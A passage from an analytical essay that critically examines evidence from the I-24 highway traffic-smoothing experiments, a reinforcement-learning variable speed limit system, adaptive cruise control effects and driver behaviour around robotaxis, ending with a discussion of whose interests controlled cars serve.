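The surrounding drivers carried no equipment, so the researchers observed them with I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 high-resolution cameras on 40 poles, each 110 to 135 feet tall, along 4.2 miles of the highway. Piccoli notes that the Tennessee Department of Transportation and Vanderbilt completed it in October 2022, a month before the test. Software finds each vehicle in the video and reconstructs its path, which gives its speed and acceleration.

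The vehicle paths are broken into pieces because bridges block the view and the software sometimes loses a car between one camera and the next. Jang and colleagues had about 600,000 pieces from each morning, averaging 311 m, so a commuter who drove all 4.2 miles would appear as about 20 separate vehicles. Pieces this short are adequate for studying speeds near a controlled vehicle but make it harder to compare whole trips. The cameras also cannot measure fuel use, so the researchers estimated it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

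### Counting the controlled vehicles

The cars drove in loops, westbound through the morning congestion and then back east. Before the test, Ameli and colleagues estimated that one loop would take 42 minutes. Each car would then pass a given point westbound 60/42 = 1.43 times an hour, so 100 cars would produce a westbound flow of 143 vehicles an hour.

Nice and colleagues put the total westbound flow in heavy congestion at 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles an hour. The planned 143 cars would be 1.8 to 2.4% of that flow. Because the cars used only three of the four lanes, Ameli and colleagues compared them with three-quarters of the traffic, which raises the estimate to between 2.4 and 3.2%.

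The fleet did slightly better than planned on the Friday, when Nice and colleagues recorded 323 westbound trips between 7 and 9 am, or about 162 an hour. This matches their reported penetration rates of 2.0 to 2.7% of all traffic and 2.7 to 3.6% of traffic in the three lanes. But drivers had the control off for part of some trips, and at most 58 cars had it on at the same time, so the share of traffic under control at any moment was somewhat lower than these rates.

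Controlled vehicles made up a smaller share of traffic on the highway than in the earlier evidence. The ring-road test had one among 21 or 22 cars, and the main simulations had one in 25. The highway had about one for every 28 to 37 vehicles in the three lanes, although the controlled vehicles sometimes bunched together.

The 100 test cars drove the road in loops, but most commuters drive it only once each morning. Matching that Friday's penetration rate with commuters' own cars would therefore take 323 equipped cars in those two hours.

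### Avoiding new queues

The loops could also have overloaded the exit where the cars turned round. Under the original plan, all 100 cars would leave the highway at Exit 57, turn left at a traffic light and return east. About 355 vehicles an hour already made that left turn during the rush. McQuade and colleagues calculated that the fleet would add 143 an hour, an increase of 40%. Ameli and colleagues assumed a quicker loop of 34 minutes on this route, which gives 176 extra vehicles an hour, or 50% more. With either increase, the line of waiting cars might have reached back onto the highway and caused a jam there.

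The team therefore split the fleet between the orange and yellow routes, which overlap in front of the cameras but turn around at different exits. If an orange loop takes 42 minutes, 67 cars on that route add about 96 left turns an hour at Exit 57, an increase of 27%. The cars also left the parking lot one at a time so they would not all reach the traffic lights together.

Before settling on the plan, Ameli and colleagues simulated the highway and its ramps with and without the fleet. They wanted the plan to have no significant effect on traffic even if all 100 cars drove like ordinary ones. They adjusted the simulation repeatedly until it roughly matched the state's vehicle counts and INRIX speeds. In one scenario, this repeated adjustment reduced the error in speeds by more than half compared with matching the counts first and then the speeds.

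Such a check was necessary because the test fleet added about 2% more vehicles to an already congested road, whereas in everyday use a controlled vehicle would replace an ordinary car. Any harm from the extra vehicles would make the control look less effective than it is.

### A week without a control group

Ameli and colleagues planned to measure changes in energy use, speed variation and how often drivers braked, but the week provided no good baseline for comparison. The table summarizes Jang and colleagues' log of the Rogues.

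| Day | Main fleet | Smaller trial | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars on ordinary ACC | 5 cars with the learned controller | The planner sent only default speeds, and the ACC responded late |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars with the learned controller | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 cars with another version | The planner was offline for about 10 minutes, and some cars mistook eastbound for westbound |
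| Thursday | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 cars with a software fix | The planner responded slowly or not at all |
| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | None | None listed |

The full fleet ran without known faults only on Friday. The consortium had built its software so that engineers could analyse one morning's data and install a new version for the next. This was a sensible way to get a new system working, but it meant that the system being tested changed from day to day.

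Jang and colleagues consider comparisons between days unreliable because traffic differs so much from one morning to the next. They therefore could not rely on Monday to show how the learned controller compares with ordinary ACC, or on Tuesday to show how traffic flows without the fleet. They state that the experiment has no counterfactual, meaning no record of what the same traffic would have done without the controlled vehicles. Switching the control on and off at random times each morning would have provided a rough counterfactual. The researchers instead compared vehicles at different distances from a controlled vehicle on the same morning.

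### One car and one wave

The clearest result comes from a single RAV4 on the Wednesday morning. Hayat and colleagues controlled it with explicit formulas instead of a neural network. At each moment, three modules each calculate an acceleration, and the car uses the lowest:

$$a_{cmd}=\min(a_{safe},\,a_{target},\,a_{MPC})$$

The first module keeps the car below the highest speed from which it could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible:

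$$v_{safe}=\sqrt{2b\left(h-s_0+\frac{v_{lead}^2}{2b_{lead}}\right)}$$

Here $h$ is the gap, $s_0$ is a safety margin, $v_{lead}$ is the speed of the car ahead, and $b$ and $b_{lead}$ are the maximum braking rates of the following car and the car ahead. If both cars can brake at 6 m/s², the gap is 20 m, the margin is 5 m and the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, the safe speed is about 16.7 m/s.

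The second module aims for a steady speed. It gets that speed from the planner or, without a connection, uses the average speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of one wave. The PI controller on the ring used the same idea. When the car ahead slows, the third module brakes as gently as it safely can.

On the highway, unlike on the ring, the radar sometimes failed to detect the car ahead, for example on a bend. If the controller kept using that car's last known speed, the automated car could settle at a speed below that of the traffic and leave a gap longer than the radar's range, which would keep it slow. Hayat and colleagues prevented this by having the controller gradually increase its estimate of the gap until the signal returned.

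The cameras recorded the RAV4 driving through a stop-and-go wave in lane 3. Hayat and colleagues compared the speeds of cars up to 1,400 m ahead of it with those of cars up to 400 m behind. The variance, which measures how widely speeds are spread, was 19.6 m²/s² ahead and 52% lower behind, at 9.4 m²/s². The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, was about 4.4 m/s ahead and 31% lower behind, at 3.1 m/s. For part of the wave, the RAV4 and the cars following it kept a fairly steady speed while the cars in front stopped and started.

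The effect faded with distance:

| Cars included behind the RAV4 | Speed variance compared with cars up to 1,400 m in front |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Each row includes all the cars in the rows above it, so for the last row to reach +5%, speeds further back must have varied enough to offset the reduction near the RAV4. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that drivers keep adding variation of their own. Hayat and colleagues write in their introduction that variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car, but their table contradicts this, because the 1.4 km refers to the cars in front.

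Comparing cars in front with cars behind is a reasonable test, because waves normally grow as they move backwards through human-driven traffic. But a wave can also weaken by itself. To check for this, Hayat and colleagues looked at lane 1, the carpool lane, which had no controlled vehicles. The wave there continued through the whole stretch. However, they give no variance for that lane, and a carpool lane may not behave like the lane next to the trucks.

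The result also may not be due to the RAV4 alone. More than 80 other project cars were running that morning, and some may have been among the vehicles in front or behind. When traffic was too slow for the control to restart, the driver followed the commanded speeds by hand with help from a researcher in the passenger seat. The test is good evidence that a steadily driven car can calm a wave for several hundred metres on a real highway, but it covers only one car and one wave, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

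### Traffic behind the rest of the fleet

Jang and colleagues studied many more vehicles, using camera data from 7 to 9 am on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. They grouped the data into 50 m bands by each vehicle's distance to the nearest controlled vehicle ahead with its control switched on. Each band contains over 2.5 million data points. Speeds varied less close behind a controlled vehicle than further away, and estimated fuel use and average speed were both lower.

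All this is consistent with the cars smoothing traffic, but there are other possible explanations. The distance to the nearest active controlled vehicle depended on where the fleet was bunched, when drivers left for a break, and where traffic allowed them to switch the control on, so it was not random. Vehicles far from any controlled vehicle may have been on emptier stretches or on the road at quieter times. Having millions of data points makes the averages more precise but does not make the groups more alike.

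The measure of variation has a similar weakness, since it pools vehicles from different times and places. If half the drivers in a group crawl through a jam at a steady 5 m/s and the other half travel at a steady 25 m/s on open road, the standard deviation of their speeds is 10 m/s, although none of them has met a stop-and-go wave. If the vehicles close behind the fleet were mostly in traffic conditions similar to one another's, their speeds would vary less even if the control had no effect.

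The fuel estimate is a rate per second, and slower cars tend to burn less per second but can still use more per kilometre. For example, a car doing 10 m/s and burning 0.8 ml of fuel a second uses 80 ml per kilometre, while a car doing 14 m/s and burning 1 ml a second uses only 71 ml. Vehicles close behind the fleet were slower, so their lower rate doesn't show that they used less fuel to reach their destinations.

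A further analysis partly addresses these problems by using only Friday's data and only speeds below 23 m/s, which excludes most free-flowing traffic. Jang and colleagues fitted an ellipse-shaped distribution to the speeds and accelerations of each of two groups of vehicles and calculated its determinant, which measures their spread. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled vehicle and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind. The ellipse's area is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller for the nearer group. This comparison seems fairer than the others, and the difference is modest.

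Jang and colleagues do not report the same analysis for traffic behind Monday's cars, which ran ordinary ACC. It would have been a useful check, because if speeds had also varied less close behind those cars, less of the effect could be attributed to the learned controller.

Jang and colleagues compare whole days, despite their own warning. Speeds on Tuesday clustered around 10 and 30 m/s, as they would if traffic kept switching between crawling and flowing freely, and the clusters were less distinct on Friday. But Tuesday had bad weather, and although the researchers describe it as a day without automated cars, their log lists eight. They also contradict themselves about the spread of speeds, describing Friday's variance as smaller than Tuesday's in the text but its standard deviation as higher in a caption. They rightly call their findings preliminary.

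### From followers to the whole road

The evidence is strongest for the controlled vehicles. They held long, steady gaps in 2021, and in 2022 the RAV4 drove steadily through part of a wave. Jang and colleagues give no separate fuel figure for the fleet on the highway. The wave the RAV4 drove through also provides good evidence that followers drove more smoothly over about 600 m, and data from the rest of the fleet provide weak evidence of the same effect.

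There is no reliable estimate of how much the project cars calmed the whole stream of traffic. On the Friday, one passed a given point every 22 seconds on average, or about every 66 seconds in each of the three lanes. At 10 m/s, project cars in the same lane would be 660 m apart, so if each had calmed the 600 m behind it, the calm stretches would almost have joined up. At 20 m/s they would be 1.3 km apart, and less than half of each lane would benefit. However, nearly all the project cars were Rogues with a different controller, and nobody has shown that a Rogue calms traffic over the same distance.

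Trade-press reports said the MegaVanderTest showed that one controlled vehicle can smooth the driving of up to 20 cars around it. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* instead links the smoothing effect of a single car to the earlier closed-track study. The figure is consistent with that study, in which the controlled vehicle shared a ring track with 20 or 21 others. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Hayat and colleagues report it from the highway.

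BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, gives the other, more recent figure: energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled vehicles. This covers only vehicles near the fleet, so it doesn't show that the consortium met its 10% target for all traffic. If the figure comes from comparing those vehicles with others further away, it also has the weaknesses described above.

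### Costs that nobody measured

Neither Jang and colleagues nor Hayat and colleagues count the lane changes that the controlled vehicles caused. Drivers who move into a long gap may make the car behind them brake, and drivers who change lanes to pass a slow car may disturb traffic in the next lane. The cameras covered every lane, so researchers could probably count these lane changes from the recordings.

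Delay is another gap in the evidence. If the controlled vehicles caused the lower speeds behind them, some followers may have arrived later. A driver slowed from 10.5 to 10 m/s along all 4.2 miles would lose about half a minute. Drivers further back might gain time if the wave died out before reaching them, so total travel time could have risen or fallen.

The studies also do not report how surrounding drivers felt about following these cars. Cameras cannot detect annoyance, and commuters who did not know about the controlled vehicles had little way to complain about them. The fleet drove 22,752 miles over the five days, far too few to detect a change in crash rates for the controlled vehicles or the cars behind them.

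The test was also too short to show whether drivers adapt. A commuter could have encountered large numbers of cars running the learned controller on three mornings at most, and might not have noticed them. Nice and colleagues call the short duration a limitation and want future tests to last for months or years.

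## Influence by systems already in daily use

A learned controller that sets speed limits instead of driving cars has influenced drivers on I-24 for far longer than the week of the MegaVanderTest. It went live on 17 miles of the highway on 8 March 2024 and was still running at the time of the main study of it, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Adaptive cruise control and robotaxis (driverless taxis) also influence the people around them every day, although nobody designed them to do so.

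### Speed limits from a learned controller

A variable speed limit is a legal limit that changes with the traffic. On I-24, the Tennessee Department of Transportation displays it on 67 overhead gantries about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds, each gantry can change to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, with the same limit for every lane. The aim is to slow drivers gradually before they reach the back of a queue. A driver approaching a queue might pass under signs for 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph in a mile and a half. Drivers can see that the signs are meant to influence them, which is less obvious when a car leaves a long gap.

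Each gantry has its own agent, a copy of the controller that chooses the limit for that gantry alone. All the agents use the same neural network, and each receives five numbers:

- the average speed of traffic near its own gantry
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the radar sensor
- the speed and occupancy near the next gantry back
- the limit that the next gantry ahead is about to show

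The agents choose in order, starting with the one furthest along the road, so a slowdown ahead can affect every choice behind it. No agent receives information about whether drivers obey.

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward for each agent as a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{match} + 0.3\,r_{step} + 0.5\,r_{speed}, \qquad r_{speed}=\frac{e^{v/70}-1}{e-1}$$

The first term, $r_{match}$, is −10 if traffic at the gantry averages 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30, and zero otherwise. The second, $r_{step}$, rewards limits that fall gradually and penalizes a limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry. In the third, $r_{speed}$, the variable $v$ is the average traffic speed in mph, capped at 70, so the term rises from 0 when traffic is stationary to 1 at 70 mph.

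Suppose traffic under a gantry is moving at 30 mph. After weighting, the agent loses 2 points for showing the wrong limit and 1.8 for showing 60 mph half a mile before a 30 mph sign. If the traffic sped up to 70 mph, the speed term would add only about 0.34 points. The agents therefore learn mainly to show limits that match the traffic and to lower them in steps. Only the speed term directly rewards a change in how people drive, and no term measures crashes.

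### From the simulator to the road

Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch of I-24 with a busy on-ramp, which took about 12.5 hours on one PC. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the speed-limit signs, because the researchers expected low compliance from real drivers in the area. Even 5% could still affect traffic, because a driver who slows down for a sign also slows the cars behind, just as a controlled vehicle does, and 5% is close to the penetration rates in the highway simulations. They suggest strengthening this effect by having some automated cars follow the posted limits.

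Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained controller on a simulation of all 34 westbound gantries, with 5%, 50% or 100% of drivers obeying. They report that it improved safety by 63.4% compared with no control, and mobility by 58.6% compared with the rule-based algorithm then in use on I-24. They measured safety by how much speeds differ between neighbouring sensors, and mobility by the length of road on which traffic is slower than 35 mph, not by crashes or journey times.

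From January 2024, the controller received live data from I-24 and chose limits that no driver saw. In March, its choices began to appear on the gantries, subject to four rules that restrict or override them:

1. **Steps.** A limit may be at most 10 mph above the one at the next gantry, as federal standards for road signs require. The software removes forbidden choices before the agent picks one.
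2. **Matching.** If an agent picks 30 mph, or picks 70 on a crowded road, the software substitutes the measured speed rounded up to a multiple of 10, as far as the step rule allows.
3. **Maximum.** Some stretches have a top limit of 55 or 65 mph, and traffic managers can set a lower one for events such as roadworks.
4. **No single peaks.** One gantry may not show a higher limit than both of its neighbours. In the sequence 30, 60, 50, the software lowers the 60 to 50. (An earlier paper by the team gives a version of this rule that would lower it to 30.)

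The traffic managers required limits close to actual speeds so that they could explain them to motorists, "even if it prevents more exotic wave dissipation designs from being implemented". The matching rule only partly enforces this requirement, because it corrects choices of 30 and 70 but not a limit of 40 or 50 on an open road.

The requirement may have a drawback. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a traffic model to estimate how much ideal speed limits could reduce delay on 5.6 km of the same corridor. In the model, the limits remove 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 58.5%. On one day, they raise the average speed in the first half of the stretch from 44 to 65 km/h and leave the second half almost unchanged. Such limits would probably have to slow drivers well before they could see a reason to slow down. The ideal limits have not been tested on real drivers.

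### How often the rules stepped in

The 2025 assessment covers 34 million decisions over six months, and its headline figure is that the learned controller's own choice was used as much as 98% of the time. This figure excludes gantries with a lower maximum, where the rules override the controller whenever traffic is light. It also counts a choice as the controller's own even if the software had already removed the options that broke the step rule.

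Most importantly, the 98% covers all hours, including nights when 70 mph is the obvious limit. During rush hours, when the choice of limit matters most, the rules changed 7% of decisions westbound in the morning and 13.5% eastbound in the afternoon, again leaving out the gantries with a lower maximum.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, also checked how closely the simulation resembled the highway. They took sensor readings from ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours, and calculated how much each set differed from every other. The real rush hours differed more from the simulated runs than from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the controller is robust to this mismatch because the rules seldom had to intervene. However, a low override rate shows only that the controller chose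 speed limits the agency would accept, which it could do without improving traffic.

### Whether the signs changed anything

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper measures whether drivers slowed down when a limit fell, even though the I-24 cameras cover seven of the westbound gantries and record the speed of every car that passes beneath them. The researchers instead judged the system by warning accuracy, reaction time to incidents, and crashes.

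To test the warnings, the researchers used camera data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to reconstruct the speeds a driver would have met along the road. If the driver would have slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have been showing 30. The learned controller got this right 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based algorithm, which ran in the background without controlling any signs. About 1.6% of the learned controller's 30 mph warnings were false, meaning traffic stayed above 40 mph.

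The controller's success rate appeared to be 98% when the researchers judged it with the roadside radar data it uses as input, but the true rate was 88.6%. Feeding it the more detailed camera data would have raised the true rate to 94%.

These rates measure how well the signs describe the traffic ahead, and they would be hard to interpret if many drivers obeyed. If a gantry shows 30 on an open road and drivers slow to 38, the warning no longer counts as false, because the sign caused the slow traffic. This probably makes little difference when few drivers obey, but it means we cannot tell from a high score whether the signs influenced anyone.

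When a crash or other unexpected incident caused congestion, the learned controller lowered the speed limits less than a minute after the congestion began, on average, while the rule-based algorithm took just over two minutes. Traffic managers took more than nine minutes to log the same kind of event. Whatever its effect on drivers, the system has clearly influenced some of these managers, who now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign that something has happened and use nearby cameras to check.

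### Crashes before and after

To assess safety, Zhang and colleagues compare crashes in the year before the variable speed limits began, in June 2023, with crashes in the year after. They divide the crashes by whether the nearest gantry was showing a lowered limit. For the year before, they ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when it would have lowered the limit. The table gives crashes per month, with the total added.

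| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit lowered (or would have been) | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limit at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The total barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Yet the abstract states that the system cut the crash rate by 26%, a figure that does not appear in the results. It may be the difference between the two trends, since it equals the 14% fall plus the 12% rise. Comparing the trends is sensible, because if crashes rose when the signs were inactive, they might otherwise have risen when the signs were active too. But the comparison should be made by dividing one ratio by the other rather than subtracting the percentages, which gives a relative fall of about 24%.

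A before-and-after comparison can show that crashes fell around the time the system started, but not why. The signs belong to a larger project that also includes lane closures around blockages and new signal timings on nearby roads. Weather also changes from year to year, and crash counts vary by chance. The 14% fall was from about 221 crashes to 190, and if crashes happen independently, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident, fell from about 86 to 43. This drop is much harder to attribute to chance, and warning drivers about a sudden queue is a plausible way to prevent such crashes.

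The comparison is even weaker evidence about the learned controller, which ran for only about the last 15 weeks of the "after" year. The rule-based algorithm ran for the rest. Switching between the two algorithms on randomly chosen days would be a much better test, and drivers would get warnings throughout. I expect variable limits to help somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% after the limits were introduced. We don't yet know whether reinforcement learning makes them safer than simple rules do.

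### Cruise control and the traffic behind it

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) can make stop-and-go waves worse, although nobody decided that it should. All seven models that Gunter and colleagues tested were string unstable, and in their line of seven cars a dip in speed grew by about 23% per car. In the earlier made-up example, a dip of 1 m/s grew to 1.8 m/s after 12 human drivers. If three of those 12 cars used ACC and each deepened the dip by 23%, it would reach 2.9 m/s. The 23% comes from a single car model at its shortest following setting, so this example illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate the effect on real roads.

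Systems already in daily use involve far more cars than any experiment. *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM)*, a report for the US government (Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar, 2024), cites sales figures showing that about half of new cars sold in the United States in the first half of 2022 could control speed and steering together, and another fifth could assist with one or the other. The figures do not show how often drivers switch these systems on.

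Field results also differ between cars and settings. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which ACC reduced throughput or amplified disturbances, and others in which longer following settings damped them. Talebpour and colleagues filmed three ACC cars from a helicopter on a highway near Chicago and saw disturbances shrink between the first car and the third, a sign of string stability.

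In that footage, the human driver directly behind the last ACC car copied its speed closely. But the three ACC cars were travelling at about the speed limit, more slowly than the traffic around them, and the driver behind them kept changing because people left when they could. Single-lane simulations and ring tracks don't allow drivers to leave in this way.

### Electric cars on cruise control

Electric motors respond faster than combustion engines and can brake smoothly by recovering energy, so an electric car on ACC might disturb traffic less. Geffen and colleagues tested this with recordings of cars on ACC from five European sites, all test tracks or quiet public roads. The recordings included 269 pairs of cars in which the follower was electric and 57 in which it had a combustion engine.

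To make the groups comparable, the researchers selected the ten following cars of each type with the most typical speed patterns. The electric cars' speeds typically varied from their cruising speed by 0.39 m/s, compared with 0.66 m/s for the others. The electric cars also followed more closely. The smaller speed variation is reasonable evidence of smoother driving, but the sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether a disturbance would grow along a line of such cars.

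The safety result rests on very little driving time. Electric cars spent 86% less of their time within one second of a collision at current speeds, but the shares were only 0.0032% for electric cars and 0.0228% for the others, from about 40 hours of driving in total. If the hours divide in proportion to the number of pairs, these shares amount to roughly four seconds for the electric cars and six for the others. At a threshold of three seconds, the electric cars did slightly worse.

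Geffen and colleagues compared four lines of cars, two led by an electric car and two by a combustion car, and used a model to estimate the emissions of the combustion cars further back. Fuel use was 1.4 to 6.2% lower behind an electric car, and nitrogen oxides were 6 to 26% lower. Carbon monoxide was 11 to 22% lower than in one of the combustion-led lines, but 18 to 34% higher than in the other.

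Carbon monoxide differed by a third between those two combustion-led lines, even though they had the same set-up. Variation between runs is therefore at least as large as the supposed effect of the electric car, and I wouldn't put much weight on the reported cut of "up to 26.2%". The cars further back were also on ACC, so the result concerns how one cruise control affects another and doesn't show whether people drive more smoothly behind electric cars.

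### How people drive around robotaxis

Robotaxis are easier to recognize than cars on cruise control. People in some cities encounter them often, since Waymo alone provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Drivers might start to take advantage of robotaxis if they learn that these cars always give way.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares the gaps drivers leave when they cut in ahead of Waymo cars and ahead of human-driven vehicles. It uses recordings that Waymo has published from its own cars' sensors, which include 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of human-driven vehicles. The difference remained when the researchers compared only vehicles at similar speeds (7.51 m and 9.25 m).

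The two groups overlap a lot. In a random pair with one cut-in from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57% of the time. Gaps under 5 m were less common in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%). The car cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap would usually have been growing. Drivers seem to take somewhat less room in front of a Waymo car, but these figures don't show that they take more dangerous risks.

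Two results also cast doubt on the measurements. The typical lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the 0.5-second minimum set in the researchers' software, whereas the one example they describe in detail took 2.5 seconds. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 m, is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. That should be impossible if both distances are measured from bumper to bumper and the manoeuvre includes that moment. The software may be detecting fragments of lane changes, or measuring the two distances differently.

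The recordings are also old. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the I-24 signs, note that Waymo has added no new driving to this collection since 2021. They compared it with helicopter footage of robotaxis in Phoenix from January 2023 and found that the Waymo dataset contains too few short gaps and too little hard braking. Newer software, different streets and the way Waymo smooths the data may each explain some of the difference.

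Missing short gaps would affect both groups in Alhuraish and colleagues' study, so the difference between them might hold even if the distances are wrong. A bigger problem is that the reactions date from a time when few people had driven near a robotaxi. Each clip lasts about nine seconds, too short to show whether the driver had met one before. People who now see several on every commute may drive more boldly around them or have stopped paying attention to them.

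### Reacting to the car or to its driving

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car they expect to give way, or they may feel safer in front of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. They cite earlier work that fits either explanation, including a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was automated.

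Drivers might also respond to how the car moves without realizing it is automated. A steady car is easier to follow, so people may keep a shorter distance behind any steady car. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) lists a study of such alternative explanations for short following distances behind automated cars.

Researchers can separate these explanations by disguising the car. Talebpour and colleagues describe a parallel government project in Ohio that collected data with some cars whose sensors were visible and others that looked ordinary. If drivers cut in closer only when they can see the sensors, they are reacting to what they believe about automated cars. If they treat both kinds of car alike, they are probably reacting to how the cars drive.

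Talebpour and colleagues state in their report's summary that people drive differently near automated vehicles, but the report supports this claim less than the summary suggests. Its sample analysis models two ACC cars, driven by members of the research team, over about ten and a half minutes. The wider collection has thousands of recorded vehicle paths in Chicago and Washington, and could support a proper study of people driving near automated vehicles.

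Wave-damping cars look like ordinary cars, but they leave long gaps and brake gently, much as a robotaxi does. If that driving style alone encourages people to cut in, looking ordinary won't prevent it. If people have to recognize the car first, the problem may appear only after a controller becomes common enough for drivers to know how it behaves.

### The comparison that matters

Automated cars already affect how commuters drive, even those who never meet an experimental one. They brake because a car ahead on adaptive cruise control braked too late, or move into a gap because a robotaxi left one. When a carmaker chooses a following distance, it affects the drivers behind as well as the buyer, even if nobody at the company has considered them. Drivers who aren't influenced by a system designed for that purpose are therefore often influenced by one that wasn't, so a fair test of a wave-damping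 controller should compare it with ordinary adaptive cruise control as well as with human driving.

Designed influence is also easier to check, at least when its designers publish their work. The I-24 sign team released the code, the reward and the override counts, so outsiders can see that the 98% figure falls at rush hour. Gunter and colleagues had to run their own road tests to find out how commercial cruise controls affect traffic.

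This is a weak argument for designing more influence, though. The planner in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator had a precise written goal of slowing the driver down. A manufacturer could make its cruise control less disruptive by adjusting how it follows the car ahead, without predicting or steering anyone's decisions.

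## Whose goals the controlled cars serve

If a carmaker adjusted its cruise control to help the drivers behind, the buyer might arrive slightly later for the sake of people who never bought the car. Whether that is fair depends on whom the car is supposed to serve, and three roles are easy to confuse. A principal may direct or stop the system. A beneficiary is someone whose interests the reward function counts. An affected person is someone whose trip the system changes but who is neither a principal nor a beneficiary.

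### Who had which role in Nashville

According to Piccoli, the carmakers Nissan, GM and Toyota took part in the 100-car test of 2022 alongside the CIRCLES universities. The table groups everyone involved by role.

| Who | Could they direct or stop the cars? | Did the reward count their costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Research funders | Only indirectly, by choosing what to pay for | No |
| University researchers | Yes, they wrote the reward and could change the software overnight | No |
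| Carmakers | Partly, since their cruise control limited what the researchers' software could command | No |
| State transport department | It could presumably have refused the test, but it did not write the reward | No |
| Hired drivers | They could switch the control off but not change its goal | Partly, through comfort and following gap |
| Drivers up to 24 places behind | No | Fuel only |
| Other drivers nearby | No | No |

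It is least clear whether the controlled cars serve the drivers following them. The wave-smoothing reward had a term for fuel use but none for travel time, so the controller was trained to save followers fuel, while any effect on their travel time was incidental. The reward was also calculated from simulated followers during training, not from real commuters.

A highway test is worth running partly because it includes people who have no role in the experiment. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), a description of the camera system, points out that closed tracks keep out unpredictable drivers but can show only so much about real traffic. The cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles a day, according to Piccoli, so the 100 project cars drove among a very large number of affected people.

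An automated car can also help whoever it serves by taking other drivers' interests into account. Molnár and colleagues argue that a controller does this when it responds to the cars behind, which makes their drivers less likely to overtake. A driver who sends speed data to such a car still cannot give it instructions.

### When the owner loses and the road gains

Suppose a controlled car arrives 60 seconds later than it would have, and each of the 24 drivers behind it arrives 5 seconds sooner. Those drivers save 120 seconds in total, so the net saving is 60 seconds. But the controlled car's owner loses time and has a good reason to switch the system off.

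Taking turns does not remove the problem. If all 25 drivers owned such a car and each led the line one day in 25, each would lose 60 seconds on that day and gain 5 seconds on each of the other 24, ending up 60 seconds ahead. A driver who switched the system off on their day in the lead would end up 120 seconds ahead, but if everyone did that, nobody would gain anything.

Paying the owner could solve this problem in principle. At $20 an hour, a minute of the owner's time is worth about 33 cents. Each follower could pay 1.4 cents toward that and would save time worth 2.8 cents. Collecting such small payments from strangers in traffic is impractical, but a road authority could give the owner a toll discount.

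Damping traffic waves probably delays a controlled car's owner by less than a minute. A car that passes each point 4.5 seconds after the car ahead, instead of 2, arrives only 2.5 seconds later. Each driver who cuts in adds about 2 seconds, so it would take nearly 30 of them to delay the owner by a minute. Taking a slower route can easily add several minutes, and most research on the conflict between the owner's interests and overall traffic flow is about route choice.

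### Giving up the faster route

If all drivers choose the quickest route for themselves, traffic settles into a user equilibrium, where all the routes in use take equally long and nobody can save time by switching. Distributing drivers differently across the routes would usually lower the average travel time.

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, use a simple model with 1,000 drivers and two routes. Route A is short but narrow, and route B is long but wide. Their travel times in minutes are

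$$t_A = 5\left[1+\left(\frac{q_A}{500}\right)^2\right],\qquad t_B = 15\left[1+\left(\frac{q_B}{800}\right)^2\right]$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the numbers of drivers on each. Solving these formulas for perfectly selfish drivers, and then for the lowest average, gives the following.

| | Drivers on A | Time on A | Drivers on B | Time on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the quicker route | 755 | 16.4 min | 245 | 16.4 min | 16.4 min |
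| Lowest average | 597 | 12.1 min | 403 | 18.8 min | 14.8 min |

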